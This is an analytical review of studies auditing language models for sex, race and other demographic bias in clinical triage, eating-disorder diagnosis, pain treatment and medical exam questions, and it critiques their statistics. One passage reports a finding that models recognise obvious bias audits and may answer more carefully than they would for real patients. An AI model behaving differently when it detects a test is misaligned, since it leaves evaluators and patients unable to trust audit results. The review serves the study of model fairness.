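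Claude's answers about 25-year-olds fit the explanation well. All 30 answers about women gave idiopathic intracranial hypertension as the diagnosis. All 30 about men mentioned it too, but 29 of them also listed a mass such as a tumour, and 29 recommended going to the emergency department.

The other two models fit this explanation less well. Gemini diagnosed IIH in every 25-year-old woman and never recommended the emergency department, even though it mentioned a mass, lesion or tumour in 26 of the 30 answers. The second step, in which the model stops considering a tumour, therefore can't fully explain the missing recommendations.

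GPT-5.4-mini diagnosed IIH in 20 of the 30 young women but sent only two of the 30 to the emergency department, so it told at least eight women without an IIH diagnosis to make an appointment. It diagnosed IIH in 16 of the 30 young men and sent 20 of the 30 to the emergency department, including at least six with an IIH diagnosis. Something other than the diagnosis must have influenced where it sent patients.

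Claude also diagnosed IIH in 26 of the 30 women aged 38 and sent all 30 to the emergency department, so the diagnosis alone evidently doesn't make Claude lower the urgency. The patient's age must matter in some other way.

Wong treats the gap's disappearance at 65 as further evidence, because IIH is rare after menopause. But every model gave at least 90% of the older patients an emergency referral, which left hardly any room for a gap. A cruder bias against young women would also disappear at 65. A better test would have the model give the urgency before the diagnosis, or would fix the diagnosis and change only the patient's sex. Wong recommends that developers separate urgency from diagnosis but didn't test whether this closes the gap.

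Claude's average severity scores barely changed, ranging from 7.0 to 8.0 out of ten across all seven versions. An audit of severity scores alone would have missed a gap of 90 percentage points in where Claude sent young patients.

### When sex should change the urgency

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) calls any change in the answer "counterfactual sensitivity" and reserves "potential bias" for changes without a clinical justification. Young women with these symptoms are more likely than young men to have IIH, so a model can reasonably put it higher on their list of diagnoses, but that alone does not show whether they can safely wait longer for a scan.

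That depends on how likely a dangerous cause is, and also on how much harm a delay would do. Let $p$ be the chance of a dangerous cause, $H$ the harm that waiting does if the cause is dangerous, and $C$ the cost of scanning today. Scanning today is better when

$$pH > C.$$

The numbers in this example are invented. Of the patients, 5% of the women and 20% of the men have a dangerous cause. A two-week delay does 100 units of harm to a patient with a dangerous cause, and a same-day scan does 1 unit of harm, counting time, money and risk.

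| Invented example | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dangerous cause | 5% | 20% |
| Expected harm from waiting | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.20 × 100 = 20 |
| Cost of a scan today | 1 | 1 |

The woman very probably has nothing dangerous, but she should still have the scan today, because the expected harm of waiting is five times that of scanning. The example also understates the harm of waiting, since it assumes that a delay does not harm patients with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, who can lose their sight.

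If the nearest scanner were hours away and a same-day scan cost 10 units, the man should go today and the woman could wait. Her sex would then be a good reason to treat her differently. A cut-off like this can turn a modest difference in risk into opposite advice, so even a gap as wide as Claude's doesn't prove that the model exaggerated the difference between the sexes. The advice should be judged by whether a young woman's risk is low enough for her to wait.

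Papilloedema is a swelling of the optic nerve, caused by raised pressure in the skull, that a doctor can see by looking into the eye. The UK guidelines in *Idiopathic intracranial hypertension* (Mollan, Davies and colleagues, 2018) call for scans of the brain and its veins within 24 hours for any patient with papilloedema, whatever their sex. Sex affects only the later tests. Women of childbearing age with a body mass index above 30 count as typical patients with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, and everyone else, including all men, needs a more thorough search for hidden causes.

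The risk in women is also substantial. Knoche, Guelsoy and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroimaging outcomes in suspected papilledema*, studied adults whom eye doctors had referred to emergency departments in Berlin. Of 124 with confirmed papilloedema, 80 had IIH and 44 had another cause, such as a tumour, a build-up of fluid or a clot. Their percentages for each sex imply that about a quarter of the women and six in ten of the men had another cause. The risk is probably lower for a 25-year-old with a headache whose eyes nobody has examined.

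Clots in the brain's veins, a dangerous cause of headache, affect three times as many women as men because of the contraceptive pill, pregnancy and the weeks after birth, according to *Challenges in Cerebral Venous Thrombosis Management*. In about a quarter of patients, raised pressure in the skull is the only sign at first. A model that treats "young woman" as a reason for reassurance fails to account for the higher risk of these clots that her age and sex also imply.

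The best evidence for letting some women wait for a scan comes from Crum, Kilgore and colleagues (2020), in *Etiology of Papilledema in Patients in the Eye Clinic Setting*. They found that 40 of 42 patients with the typical profile (obese women aged 15 to 45 with no signs of damage to a particular part of the brain) had idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH). They conclude that all patients with papilloedema need a scan, but these women may not need one as urgently if their sight isn't in danger.

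With only 42 patients, though, the true share with another cause could be from under 1% to about 16%. Wong also didn't include the patient's weight in the message, and the models couldn't request it, so they couldn't determine whether she fitted this profile.

Wong argues that the symptoms call for urgent assessment in both sexes, but acknowledges that the study can't show which sex's referral rate is closer to correct, because no clinicians assessed the same message. The emergency department may not be the only good answer, since Knoche and colleagues suggest that stable patients can have an MRI scan within 24 to 48 hours, and only one of their 225 patients needed urgent surgery. A doctor's appointment the next morning would be defensible, though not one three weeks later. Many of the models' "doctor's appointment" answers for women also recommended an urgent or prompt assessment, so the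 difference in waiting time might be smaller than the table suggests.

For patients with a blood clot in the lung, GPT-4 ranked panic higher in women than in men but still ranked the clot first. In the headache study, by contrast, the stereotype may have changed where the patient went.

### One headache and 9,346 emergency cases

The 30 runs of each version measure how a model responds to one message, so they can't show how it would treat women with chest pain, or even women who described the same headache differently. Idiopathic intracranial hypertension is unusually likely to produce this kind of error, because it is strongly linked to both sex and age and sounds less alarming than a tumour.

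*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), a much broader test, found more mixed results. It swapped the patient's sex and first name in 9,346 cases built from real emergency records in Boston, and had five models rate each case's urgency. The table shows the ratio of cases where the woman got the less urgent rating to cases where the man did. A ratio above 1 means the model disadvantaged women more often.

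| Model | Ratio |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.15 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 1.11 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.92 |

The ratios for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral are consistent with no bias toward either sex. Nemotron was slightly biased against men. DeepSeek's ratio was 3.88 for neurological complaints, which agrees with the headache study, but it was 9.1 for chest pain, where the woman fared worse in 91 pairs and the man in 10.

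Age had the opposite effect to the one Wong found. Gemini-3-Flash had a ratio of 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 2.13 for those aged 65 or over. Wong tested a later Gemini model on a different task, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a developer who read only the headache study might check for bias against young women and not older women.

### Anorexia in men and women

McCalla and colleagues tested ten models, a cheaper and a more capable one from each of five families (GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral). None of these models is current. The researchers wrote 1,152 vignettes, half describing unmistakable anorexia and half deliberately ambiguous. Each began with a header giving the patient's sex, race or ethnicity, age group, income and English proficiency, and whether the patient lived in a city. The vignettes in a matched pair differed in only one of these details.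 The models had to reply to each vignette with a single psychiatric diagnosis, which produced 11,520 answers.

The models diagnosed anorexia in almost every clear case, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed it in 17.5% of women and 29.8% of men.

The usual human error is the reverse, overlooking eating disorders in men. Paslakis (2026), in *Eating Disorders in Boys and Men*, reports that up to one in four people with an eating disorder is male, but that patients and health professionals often think of these as women's disorders. The standard questionnaires, which researchers developed for women, can miss men who want to be muscular instead of thin. *Screening, assessment and diagnosis in the eating disorders* cites a study in which clinicians were less likely to refer men than women to a specialist service, even after diagnosing them.

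The models' higher rate of anorexia diagnoses for men can't come from exaggerating real frequencies, as the headache result might, because anorexia is more common in women. McCalla and colleagues acknowledge that the result partly contradicts the human pattern. Yet the overall figures don't support the warning in their clinical advice that models could misdirect male patients' care by steering them away from an anorexia diagnosis.

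Among Latine patients (the study's gender-neutral term for Latino and Latina patients), the models diagnosed anorexia less often in men than in women. They gave this diagnosis in only 7 of 720 answers about Latine men, or 1%, compared with 13.8% for Latine women. For the other three racial and ethnic groups combined, the rate was about 39% for men and 19% for women. An average over all men would hide how rarely the models diagnosed anorexia in Latine men.

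The figures also don't show that the models overlooked women's eating disorders. The models diagnosed depression less often in women too (37% against 49% in men), so about 45% of the answers for women fell into the remaining categories, compared with 21% for men. Those categories include two other eating disorders, atypical anorexia and avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder. Some women who weren't diagnosed with anorexia may therefore still have received a diagnosis that would lead to similar care.

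Race and ethnicity had larger effects than sex:

| Group | Diagnosed with anorexia | Diagnosed with depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latine | 7.4% | 71% |

Asian patients got the anorexia diagnosis most often, at 46.4%. The paper describes Latine patients as "over 9 times more likely" than White patients to get a depression diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio. The percentages in the table show that Latine patients got the diagnosis 2.9 times as often as White patients, and Black patients 2.5 times as often. These are still large differences for patients with identical symptoms, and all ten models gave the diagnosis to Black patients more often than to White patients.

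It's unclear which diagnosis was right. McCalla and colleagues describe the ambiguous cases as mainly consistent with anorexia, but in the example they print, the patient "denies preoccupation with food or weight" and a body image assessment found nothing unusual. The patient also has a poor appetite, low motivation and flat emotions after a stressful event, so depression seems at least as plausible. For a case like that, the models' lower anorexia rate for women could be the more accurate one, and a higher depression rate isn't necessarily an error.

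No human clinicians judged these vignettes, so the comparison with them is also indirect. Fürtjes, Luther and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical decisions on diagnosis and indication for treatment*, gave different cases to 308 trainee psychotherapists. Of the trainees who read about an underweight patient with anorexia, 97% recognised an eating disorder, compared with 82% when the same patient had lost a lot of weight but was still at a normal weight. This shows that departures from the stereotype can mislead people, but the study didn't vary the patient's sex, and weight is clinical information in a way that a sex label isn't.

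An earlier experiment, reported in *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health* (Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues, 2025), tested ChatGPT-4 on male and female versions of 30 published eating disorder cases. The model gave men and women nearly identical scores for eating disorder symptoms, but it gave the men a lower score for the mental side of their quality of life (12.8 against 15.1). The difference was only just statistically significant.

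As McCalla and colleagues acknowledge, the design can't show why the patient's details changed the diagnoses. Noise probably doesn't explain the overall gap between the sexes, though. When they reran some of the vignettes on eight of the models at a slightly different temperature, only 2.5% of the diagnoses changed. Even if all of those changes came from the ambiguous half, only about 5% of the diagnoses in that half would have changed, and random changes wouldn't be expected to favour one sex. The gap was 12 points in one direction.

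They suggest that training meant to reduce stereotypes may have overcorrected, so that the models avoid diagnosing women with conditions people associate with women. That would explain the lower rates of both anorexia and depression. But the cheaper Llama and Mistral models diagnosed anorexia more often in women than in men, so any overcorrection doesn't affect every model.

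## Pain treatment under labels, names and doubting words

Doctors have no test that measures pain, so they decide whether to give painkillers partly by whether they believe the patient, and stereotypes can easily affect that judgment. Since 2021, researchers have tested whether language models undertreat the same patients that doctors do. Newer models have mostly treated patients more equally than the first ones did.

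### A two-point gap in GPT-3

*Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of pain cases that later studies have reused. A clinician wrote 50 cases in which the right answer is to offer an opioid, ten for each of five kinds of pain, such as chronic cancer pain and pain after surgery. The researchers gave each patient eight identities in turn, combining four racial or ethnic groups with two sexes, and indicated each identity with both a label and a matching first name. They then asked GPT-2 and GPT-3 whether to prescribe the drug and whether the dose should be low or high.

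The measure was the probability that the model would answer "No", which can reveal shifts too small to change an answer. For GPT-3, the average probability ranged from 24.8% for White men to 26.6% for Black women. Of the 28 comparisons between groups, 13 were significant after correction, and women from minority groups generally fared worst. GPT-2 showed a different pattern that mostly disadvantaged Asian men.

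If GPT-3 picked "Yes" or "No" in proportion to their probabilities, it would refuse treatment to about 18 more patients per thousand among Black women than among White men. The researchers set the temperature to zero, and "No" never reached 50%, so GPT-3 refused nobody. The flip rate was therefore zero, even though the probabilities differed in the same direction as doctors' decisions.

Both models also predate the practice of training models to follow instructions and avoid offensive remarks. Young and Matthews conclude that Q-Pain shows a model can learn the disparity from text, but this doesn't mean current models have it.

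### Forty real patients

Young, Enichen and colleagues (2024), in *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations*, found that neither race nor sex affected GPT-4's and Gemini's pain ratings, or which opioid the models recommended, when and at what dose. (This is Cameron Young, not the Richard Young of Young and Matthews.) They took 40 real cases of abdominal pain, back pain, headache or muscle and joint pain, and gave each patient every combination of six racial or ethnic groups and two sexes, for a total of 480 cases per model.

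The models differed more from each other than by patients' race or sex. Gemini had twice GPT-4's odds of recommending a strong opioid. It did so despite rating pain lower, according to Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences*. The paper's abstract says Gemini was more likely to call pain "severe", but the odds ratio it reports, 0.57, means Gemini was less likely to, which agrees with the hospital's account.

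This null result is weaker than it sounds, because each model saw only 80 cases per racial group. Suppose a third of patients get a strong opioid, and the analysis ignores the fact that the same 40 patients appear in every group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two groups, the gap would have to be about

$$2.8\times\sqrt{\frac{2\times\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{2}{3}}{80}}\approx 0.21,$$

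or 21 percentage points. The gap between Black and White patients with broken limbs in the emergency-room study was 17 points, so this study could easily have missed a disparity as large as the human one.

A much larger study did find differences, though mostly not the expected ones. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, gave ten models 1,000 invented pain cases, half of them cancer cases, with 33 labels and an unlabelled control. For patients without cancer, the models recommended opioids in 37.7% of unlabelled cases and 41.0% of cases labelled Black and unhoused. The models were less likely to recommend an opioid for low-income patients than for the control.

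Omar and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.73 for Black unhoused patients, which seems much larger than a difference of 3 percentage points. The odds ratio probably describes the shift within a borderline case, while the percentages average over many cases with clear answers. The odds ratio for White unhoused patients was 1.61, so most of the effect came from housing status rather than race. The models also rated unhoused patients as a higher risk for addiction, drug-seeking and poor compliance, which makes the extra opioids hard to justify.

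The average pain scores in that study were almost identical across groups, possibly because the models copied the patient's own rating out of ten, which every case included, instead of assessing pain. When Young and Matthews included a patient rating in a pilot, two of their four models copied it every time, and the other two copied it in 83% and 61% of answers. They removed the rating from their main tests, so the models had to judge pain from details such as a patient pacing the room or guarding a broken leg.

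### Labels and names in 17 models

Young and Matthews's pain audit, published in November 2026, is the most thorough test so far of whether models undertreat minority patients' pain. In the smaller of its two studies, four open-weight models assessed six cases, including a kidney stone, a broken thigh bone and a migraine. The larger study tested 24 configurations of 17 models, where a configuration is one model with particular settings, such as reasoning switched on. All 24 configurations assessed the same six cases, and 17 of them also assessed the 50 Q-Pain cases. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and an open-weight model released the month before publication.

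Each patient had one of the same eight identities as in Q-Pain, but the researchers tested the label and the name separately. They compared each patient with a White man with the same case and, where possible, the same random seed. A seed is the number that starts a model's random choices, so reusing it should remove some of the random variation from the comparison. This helped for some models and made no difference for others.

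In the smaller study, an apparent bias against White men came almost entirely from one of the two names used for them. When names were the only cue, Gemma 3 rated pain slightly higher for all seven other identities than for White men. Its ratings for those other patients averaged 0.13 points higher than for "Greg Baker" but only 0.01 points higher than for "Todd Walsh". Young and Matthews used two names for each group, and if Greg Baker had been the only name for White men, they might have reported a racial bias. They didn't formally test the difference between the two names, so Greg Baker's lower ratings may be due to chance.

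In the larger study, none of the 1,386 comparisons survived correction for the number of tests, and only 25 fell below the usual 5% threshold before correction. The total is less impressive than it looks, because 672 of the comparisons used the six-case set and could never have survived. If identity makes no difference, each case is equally likely to favour either patient. Even when all six cases point the same way, the probability of a result that extreme is

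$$\frac{2}{2^6}=\frac{1}{32}\approx 3\%,$$

which is far too high to survive correction for hundreds of tests, or even for seven. The other 714 comparisons, on the Q-Pain cases, are the real evidence. The reported results were weak enough that none would have survived correction over those 714 alone.

Young and Matthews also applied a less strict correction within each set of seven comparisons that shared a configuration, cue and outcome. Six results remained significant, all of which came from Q-Pain cases with explicit labels and favoured Black patients. In four of them, a model rated a Black patient's pain 0.15 to 0.17 points higher than a White man's. In the other two, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids about 10 percentage points more often to Black men and Black women than to White men.

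The Q-Pain tests included 102 such sets, so chance alone could produce false alarms in about five, and the six results came from exactly five sets. At least some models probably do favour Black patients slightly, because chance would have scattered the results across all seven identities and in both directions. This fits GPT-4's tendency to treat White men as the most likely to exaggerate their pain. Like Lee and colleagues, Young and Matthews suspect a side effect of training but didn't test this.

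In the audit, pain ratings were not consistently higher for either sex. Liu and colleagues found a small gap when their Chinese models rated statements about pain treatment on a five-point scale. In two cases, the models agreed more when the patient was a man, by 0.13 and 0.17 points.

### Equal pain ratings, uncertain opioid decisions

Young and Matthews tested whether the patients were treated equally by setting margins for differences they considered unimportant. They counted a difference as equivalent to zero only if its whole 90% confidence interval lay inside the margin. The margin was one point out of ten for pain ratings, half the change usually considered important to patients, and 10 percentage points for opioid decisions.

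All 574 differences in pain ratings in the larger study met this standard. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 would have met it even with a margin of a quarter of a point. In the smaller study, the pain ratings were also equivalent, but the opioid decisions weren't shown to be equivalent for any of the four models. The intervals for those decisions ran from a 25 percentage point lower chance of getting a strong opioid to a 20 percentage point higher chance.

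Much of this contrast arises because the researchers averaged ratings for one result and yes-or-no decisions for the other. With six cases, changing one rating by one point moves the average by 0.17 points, well inside the margin of one point, while changing one yes-or-no decision moves it by 17 percentage points, well outside the margin of 10. The ratings also varied very little. Llama 3.2 gave each case one fixed score whoever the patient was, so its equal ratings are weak evidence of how it would treat patients when the severity was uncertain.

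The Q-Pain results are more precise because, with 50 cases, one changed decision moves the average by only 2 points. Decisions about whether to offer an opioid were equivalent in 229 of 238 comparisons, and decisions to recommend the high dose were equivalent in 222. Every interval ruled out a gap of 17 points, so these models almost certainly don't have a disparity on these cases as large as the one in the emergency-room study, but they could have a smaller one.

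The cases may also have been too easy to reveal bias, since a stereotype is more likely to change a close decision than an obvious one. In all 50, the clinician's answer was to offer an opioid, and nine of the 17 configurations offered one to White men at least 95% of the time. Young and Matthews acknowledge other limits, including that every test used a short English prompt and a fixed answer format, and that they wrote their hypotheses after seeing the smaller study's results.

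### The same patient and very different doses

The choice of model affected pain treatment recommendations far more than the patient's race or sex did. The table shows what some of the configurations recommended for White men in the Q-Pain cases when the prompt stated their race and sex.

| Model and settings | Offered an opioid | Recommended the high dose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, compressed local copy | 74% | 6% |
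| Gemma 3 12B, fuller-precision copy on a commercial server | 76% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | 97% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | 84% | 8% |
| gpt-oss 120B, low reasoning effort | 97% | 36% |
| gpt-oss 120B, high reasoning effort | 89% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% | 93% |

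Across the panel, the share of responses with the high dose ranged from 6% to 93%, with Llama the highest. The Q-Pain researchers designed the cases so that either dose would be acceptable, so Llama's 93% is not an error rate. But a patient whose hospital used Llama would nearly always get the higher dose, while one whose hospital used the local copy of Gemma would rarely get it.

The most surprising result comes from two copies of Gemma, which are the same model at different levels of numerical precision. Their pain ratings were almost identical, but the copy on the commercial server recommended the high dose five times as often. The software, provider and prompt format also differed, so the study can't show which of these differences caused the gap in recommendations. A hospital therefore can't rely on tests, including fairness tests, that somebody else ran on a different copy of its model.

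### Why the cue changes the verdict

Young and Matthews used names because a model might respond more guardedly to "a Black woman" than to a patient called Lakisha Washington. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested how much the kind of cue matters. They sent 14.8 million prompts asking for advice about health, salaries or the law to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. In the health prompts, a user described a symptom and asked whether to see a doctor.

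The researchers signalled that a user was Black or White in four ways: an explicit label, a first name, an earlier conversation, or a message in African American English (compared with the same message in standard English). They then measured how each cue shifted the model's answers. The kind of cue affected these shifts more than the race it signalled. Shifts for Black and White users were almost the same under the same kind of cue, with an average correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was only 0.66 for users of one race under different kinds of cue.

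For race, at least two kinds of cue produced significantly opposite results in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, including all three for salary and at least two of the three for health. An auditor who used only one kind of cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the bias 32% of the time for race and 23% for sex. The majority could be wrong, however. With millions of prompts, even a tiny difference can count as a reversal, and many of the gaps for names and earlier conversations were close to zero.

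One explanation is that models often don't infer race from a name. Tonneau and colleagues asked each model to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 identified 99% of the users with a "Black" label as Black, but only 9% to 36% of those with a typically Black first name, depending on the list of names. For Llama 3.1, the range for names was 5% to 11%. The Q-Pain names come from one of those lists. The pain audit may therefore have found no bias under names partly because the models didn't infer the patient's race. That result is reassuring about patients with those names, but it can't show how a model would treat a patient it had identified as Black.

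A cue can also change a model's answer without suggesting race. OLMo 2 never predicted from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed either other model's. It may have been responding to grammar or reading level. A Black patient who writes in that dialect would still get better or worse advice because of it, but removing racial stereotypes from the model wouldn't fix the difference.

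A second comparison of cues, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), also reports that different cues lead to different disparities, and that highly explicit cues produce stronger bias than subtle ones. This matches the pain audit, where the tilt towards Black patients was weaker with names than with labels.

The format of the question can also matter. An earlier report said that models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for this reversal in five models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the name. They didn't find it, and none of the 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction. The method could detect bias, because it picked up disparities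 that the researchers had planted.

However, the models favoured whichever candidate came first in the list, and this effect was as large as any demographic effect in the study. An auditor who always listed the White patient first could mistake it for racial bias. Young and Matthews attribute the large effect to the difference between rating and ranking, but Vohra and Ravikiran attribute it to the order of the list. They also found that models recognised an obvious audit nearly every time. A model that recognises a test of bias may answer more carefully than it would about a real patient, so null results from prompts that state the patient's race in the first line call for caution.

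### Notes that doubt or blame the patient

Real medical notes also contain the writer's opinion of the patient. A doctor can write that a man "has" severe pain or that he "insists" he has it. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a Johns Hopkins University study, tested how nine models respond to such wording. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

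The researchers wrote four neutral notes, each about a patient with a different condition: sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) or fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain. They then changed the wording in 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 places. Of the 21 changes, seven cast doubt on the patient, seven blamed the patient and seven disparaged the patient's character. They made 128 copies of every version, varying the patient's name, age, sex and race. The patients with sickle cell disease were all Black, and their copies varied sexual orientation instead of race.

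Each model chose one of four treatments, which the researchers scored from 0 for the least intensive to 100 for the most. For sickle cell disease, the options ranged from a non-opioid painkiller to a large dose of hydromorphone, a strong opioid. The stigmatising wording lowered the scores overall in all nine models, although some models' scores held steady in certain conditions. Changing a single sentence lowered the scores by a statistically significant amount, and changing more sentences lowered them further. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia and smallest for sickle cell disease.

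The statistical test can overstate the significance of the single sentence's effect because it treats the 128 nearly identical copies of a note as separate evidence. A small shift in one note can therefore look very convincing. The study also has only four underlying notes, all by the same team. But the effect has the same direction across nine models and increases with each added dose, so the overall result is unlikely to be noise.

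The wording had a much larger effect on treatment than the patient's name, age, sex, race or sexual orientation. This supports the finding that recent models respond little to explicit labels in pain cases. It also resembles the triage study in which a psychiatric history or homelessness moved sicker patients down the queue but race did not. But the comparison favours wording, because the wording could change in as many as 21 places while a label changes only a few words. Comparing one stigmatising sentence with one label would be fairer.

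### Whether only the tone changed

The notes don't support Huang and colleagues' claim that only the tone of the notes changed. The researchers base this on the vital signs and laboratory results, which stayed the same. The table compares some of the paired passages.

| Neutral note | Stigmatising note | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Still has 10/10 pain | "Is insisting" that his pain is still a 10 | Only the writer's belief in him |
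| Declined a referral to a weight clinic | Refused the referral | Almost none |
| Sometimes needs more oxycodone than prescribed | "Frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | It happens more often, and he runs out |
| Couldn't get his last refill of a preventive drug | Is "poorly compliant" with the drug | One missed refill becomes a habit |
| Seems distressed | Has been swearing at a nurse | A new event |
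| Knee movement is limited by discomfort | "Poor effort" when the doctor tests the knee | A different examination finding |
| Has stopped drinking for 18 months | Claims to have stopped drinking | His sobriety is in doubt |

Some of these changes are medically relevant. Whether a patient with alcohol-related cirrhosis has really stopped drinking matters for a liver transplant referral, which was one of the treatments the models could choose. A patient who often runs out of oxycodone early may be misusing it, but that doesn't make a lower dose correct. People used to large doses of opioids usually need more for the same relief, so the patient may be running out because the prescription is too small. A model that gives this patient less could be responding to relevant information and still be making a mistake.

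The study's second measure has the same problem. The researchers asked the models ten questions about their attitude to the patient, including how likely he was to abuse drugs or ignore medical advice and how frustrating he was to care for. Scores fell sharply in every model and condition. But a reader who learns that a man overuses oxycodone, skips his medication and swears at nurses should answer some of those questions differently. The scores would be better evidence of prejudice if the two notes had described the same behaviour.

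The strongest support for the tone explanation is that doubt lowered the treatment scores more than blame or insults did, even though the doubting passages mostly add the fewest facts. Many of them only replace "has" with "claims" or "insists". Even that change conveys more than tone, because the writer has met the patient and the model hasn't, so the writer's doubt could be evidence. But if the doubt is a prejudice, a model that relies on it will pass the prejudice on.

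Another part of the study suggests that the facts in the stigmatising notes, rather than their tone, affect treatment choices. The researchers asked models to rewrite the notes in neutral language, keeping every clinically relevant fact, and then choose a treatment. They tried this with the most affected model for each condition, and it worked less well than letting the model reason for longer. Huang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognise stigmatising language. However, even a perfect rewrite would still include the fact that the patient often runs out of oxycodone early. If that fact is why models choose a lower dose, neutral wording won't raise it. Giving models the same fact in neutral and stigmatising language would separate the two explanations.

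Doubting words can lead to racial disparities in treatment even when a model ignores the word "Black". Huang and colleagues cite research on racial bias in how doctors record patients' credibility. If doctors write "claims" more often about Black patients, a model that recommends less treatment when a note contains that word will recommend less for Black patients on average. An audit that changes only "Black" to "White" would miss this disparity, because both versions of the note would contain the same doubting words.

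## Religion, ethnicity and custom added to medical exam questions

In many of the pain cases, several doses were acceptable, so researchers could show that two patients got different treatment but not which patient got the better answer. Exam questions avoid this problem because each has one correct answer. If a model answers a question correctly until the patient is described as Muslim or gay, the added detail made its answer worse. The studies here that use exam questions take them from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, and none tested a current model.

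### One question in five versions

In January 2026, Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri published a test built on 150 randomly chosen MedQA questions. They had a language model add details about Indigenous Canadian, Middle Eastern Muslim and Southeast Asian patients. For each group, one version used a label, one mentioned a custom and one did both. With the original and a neutral control, each question had 11 versions, for a total of 1,650 items. A clinician confirmed that the additions never changed the correct answer.

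The table applies the edits for the Muslim patient to a simplified question about chest pain.

| Version | How the case begins |
|---|---|
| Original | A 35-year-old man has chest pain that began last night |
| Neutral control | The patient came with a relative and showed identification; the rest is unchanged |
| Label only | A 35-year-old Muslim man from a large Middle Eastern city has chest pain that began last night |
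| Custom only | A 35-year-old man has chest pain that began during evening prayer at a mosque |
| Label and custom | A 35-year-old Muslim man from a large Middle Eastern city has chest pain that began during evening prayer at a mosque |

The neutral control is an imperfect match because it adds one sentence about registration, while the last version adds two details, including how the symptoms started. Muslim prayer involves bowing and kneeling, so a model might reasonably consider movement as a cause of the pain. A closer control would have the pain begin while the man was watching television.

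### How many answers changed

The table shows results for the two strongest models when they had to reply with only a letter. It converts their accuracy into correct answers out of 150, so each question is worth two-thirds of a percentage point. The ranges cover the three cultural groups.

| Model | Original | Neutral | Label only | Custom only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 139 | 136 | 135–137 | 134–138 | 128–131 |
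| DeepSeek-R1 | 139 | 141 | 138–142 | 139–141 | 130–131 |

Adding only a label or only a custom had almost no effect beyond that of the neutral sentence. With both, GPT-5.2 averaged about nine fewer correct answers than on the original questions (6.2 percentage points) and six fewer than with the neutral sentence (4.2 points). DeepSeek-R1 also averaged about nine fewer than on the original questions (5.8 points), but 11 fewer than with the neutral sentence (7.1 points). GPT-5.2's drop was therefore slightly larger than DeepSeek-R1's when measured against the original questions, but clearly smaller when measured against the neutral version. The order reversed only because the neutral sentence happened to lower GPT-5.2's score by three answers and raise DeepSeek-R1's by two.

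It was the combination of a label and a custom that lowered accuracy, and it did so in all five models and for all three groups, whichever baseline is used. When the models had to explain their answers, the average drop from the original shrank to 2.7 points for GPT-5.2 but was still 5.2 for DeepSeek-R1. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri conclude that models are more sensitive to labels than to customs, but these results don't support that, since DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with a label alone than on the original questions.

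### P-values that can't be right

For every model and kind of edit, the paper reports a p-value below $10^{-14}$, which would practically rule out chance. It also gives 95% confidence intervals for the combined edits when models explained their answers, and 12 of the 15 include zero. The three that exclude zero are DeepSeek-R1's for Muslim and Southeast Asian patients and the smaller MedGemma model's for Southeast Asian patients. The paper's text also includes DeepSeek-R1's result for Indigenous patients in this group, but the printed interval contains zero, running from −9.5 to +0.7.

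The p-values come from Cochran's Q test, which compares the number of correct answers across several versions of the same questions. For $k$ versions,

$$Q=\frac{k(k-1)\sum_j (G_j-\bar G)^2}{\sum_i L_i(k-L_i)},$$

where $G_j$ is the number of correct answers in version $j$, $\bar G$ is their average, and $L_i$ is the number of versions in which the model got question $i$ right. In the letter-only test, DeepSeek-R1 got 139 of the original questions right and 139, 141 and 141 of the custom-only ones. The most significant result those totals allow is for just two questions to change, each right in two of the four versions. Then

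$$Q=\frac{4\times 3\times 4}{2\times 2\times 2}=6,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.11. Any other pattern of answers with the same totals gives a larger one. The published value is therefore wrong, at least here. One possible explanation is that the test compared the five models with each other. Their accuracy ranged from 54% to 93%, so that comparison would easily produce tiny p-values, but it has nothing to do with culture.

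The individual changes are small enough to be due to chance. When GPT-5.2 explained its answers, the combined edits for Indigenous patients turned nine right answers wrong and four wrong answers right. If each of those 13 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 27% of the time. The best evidence for a real effect is that accuracy fell consistently across models. This is weaker evidence than 15 independent results would be, because every model answered the same 150 questions and one confusing addition could mislead all of them.

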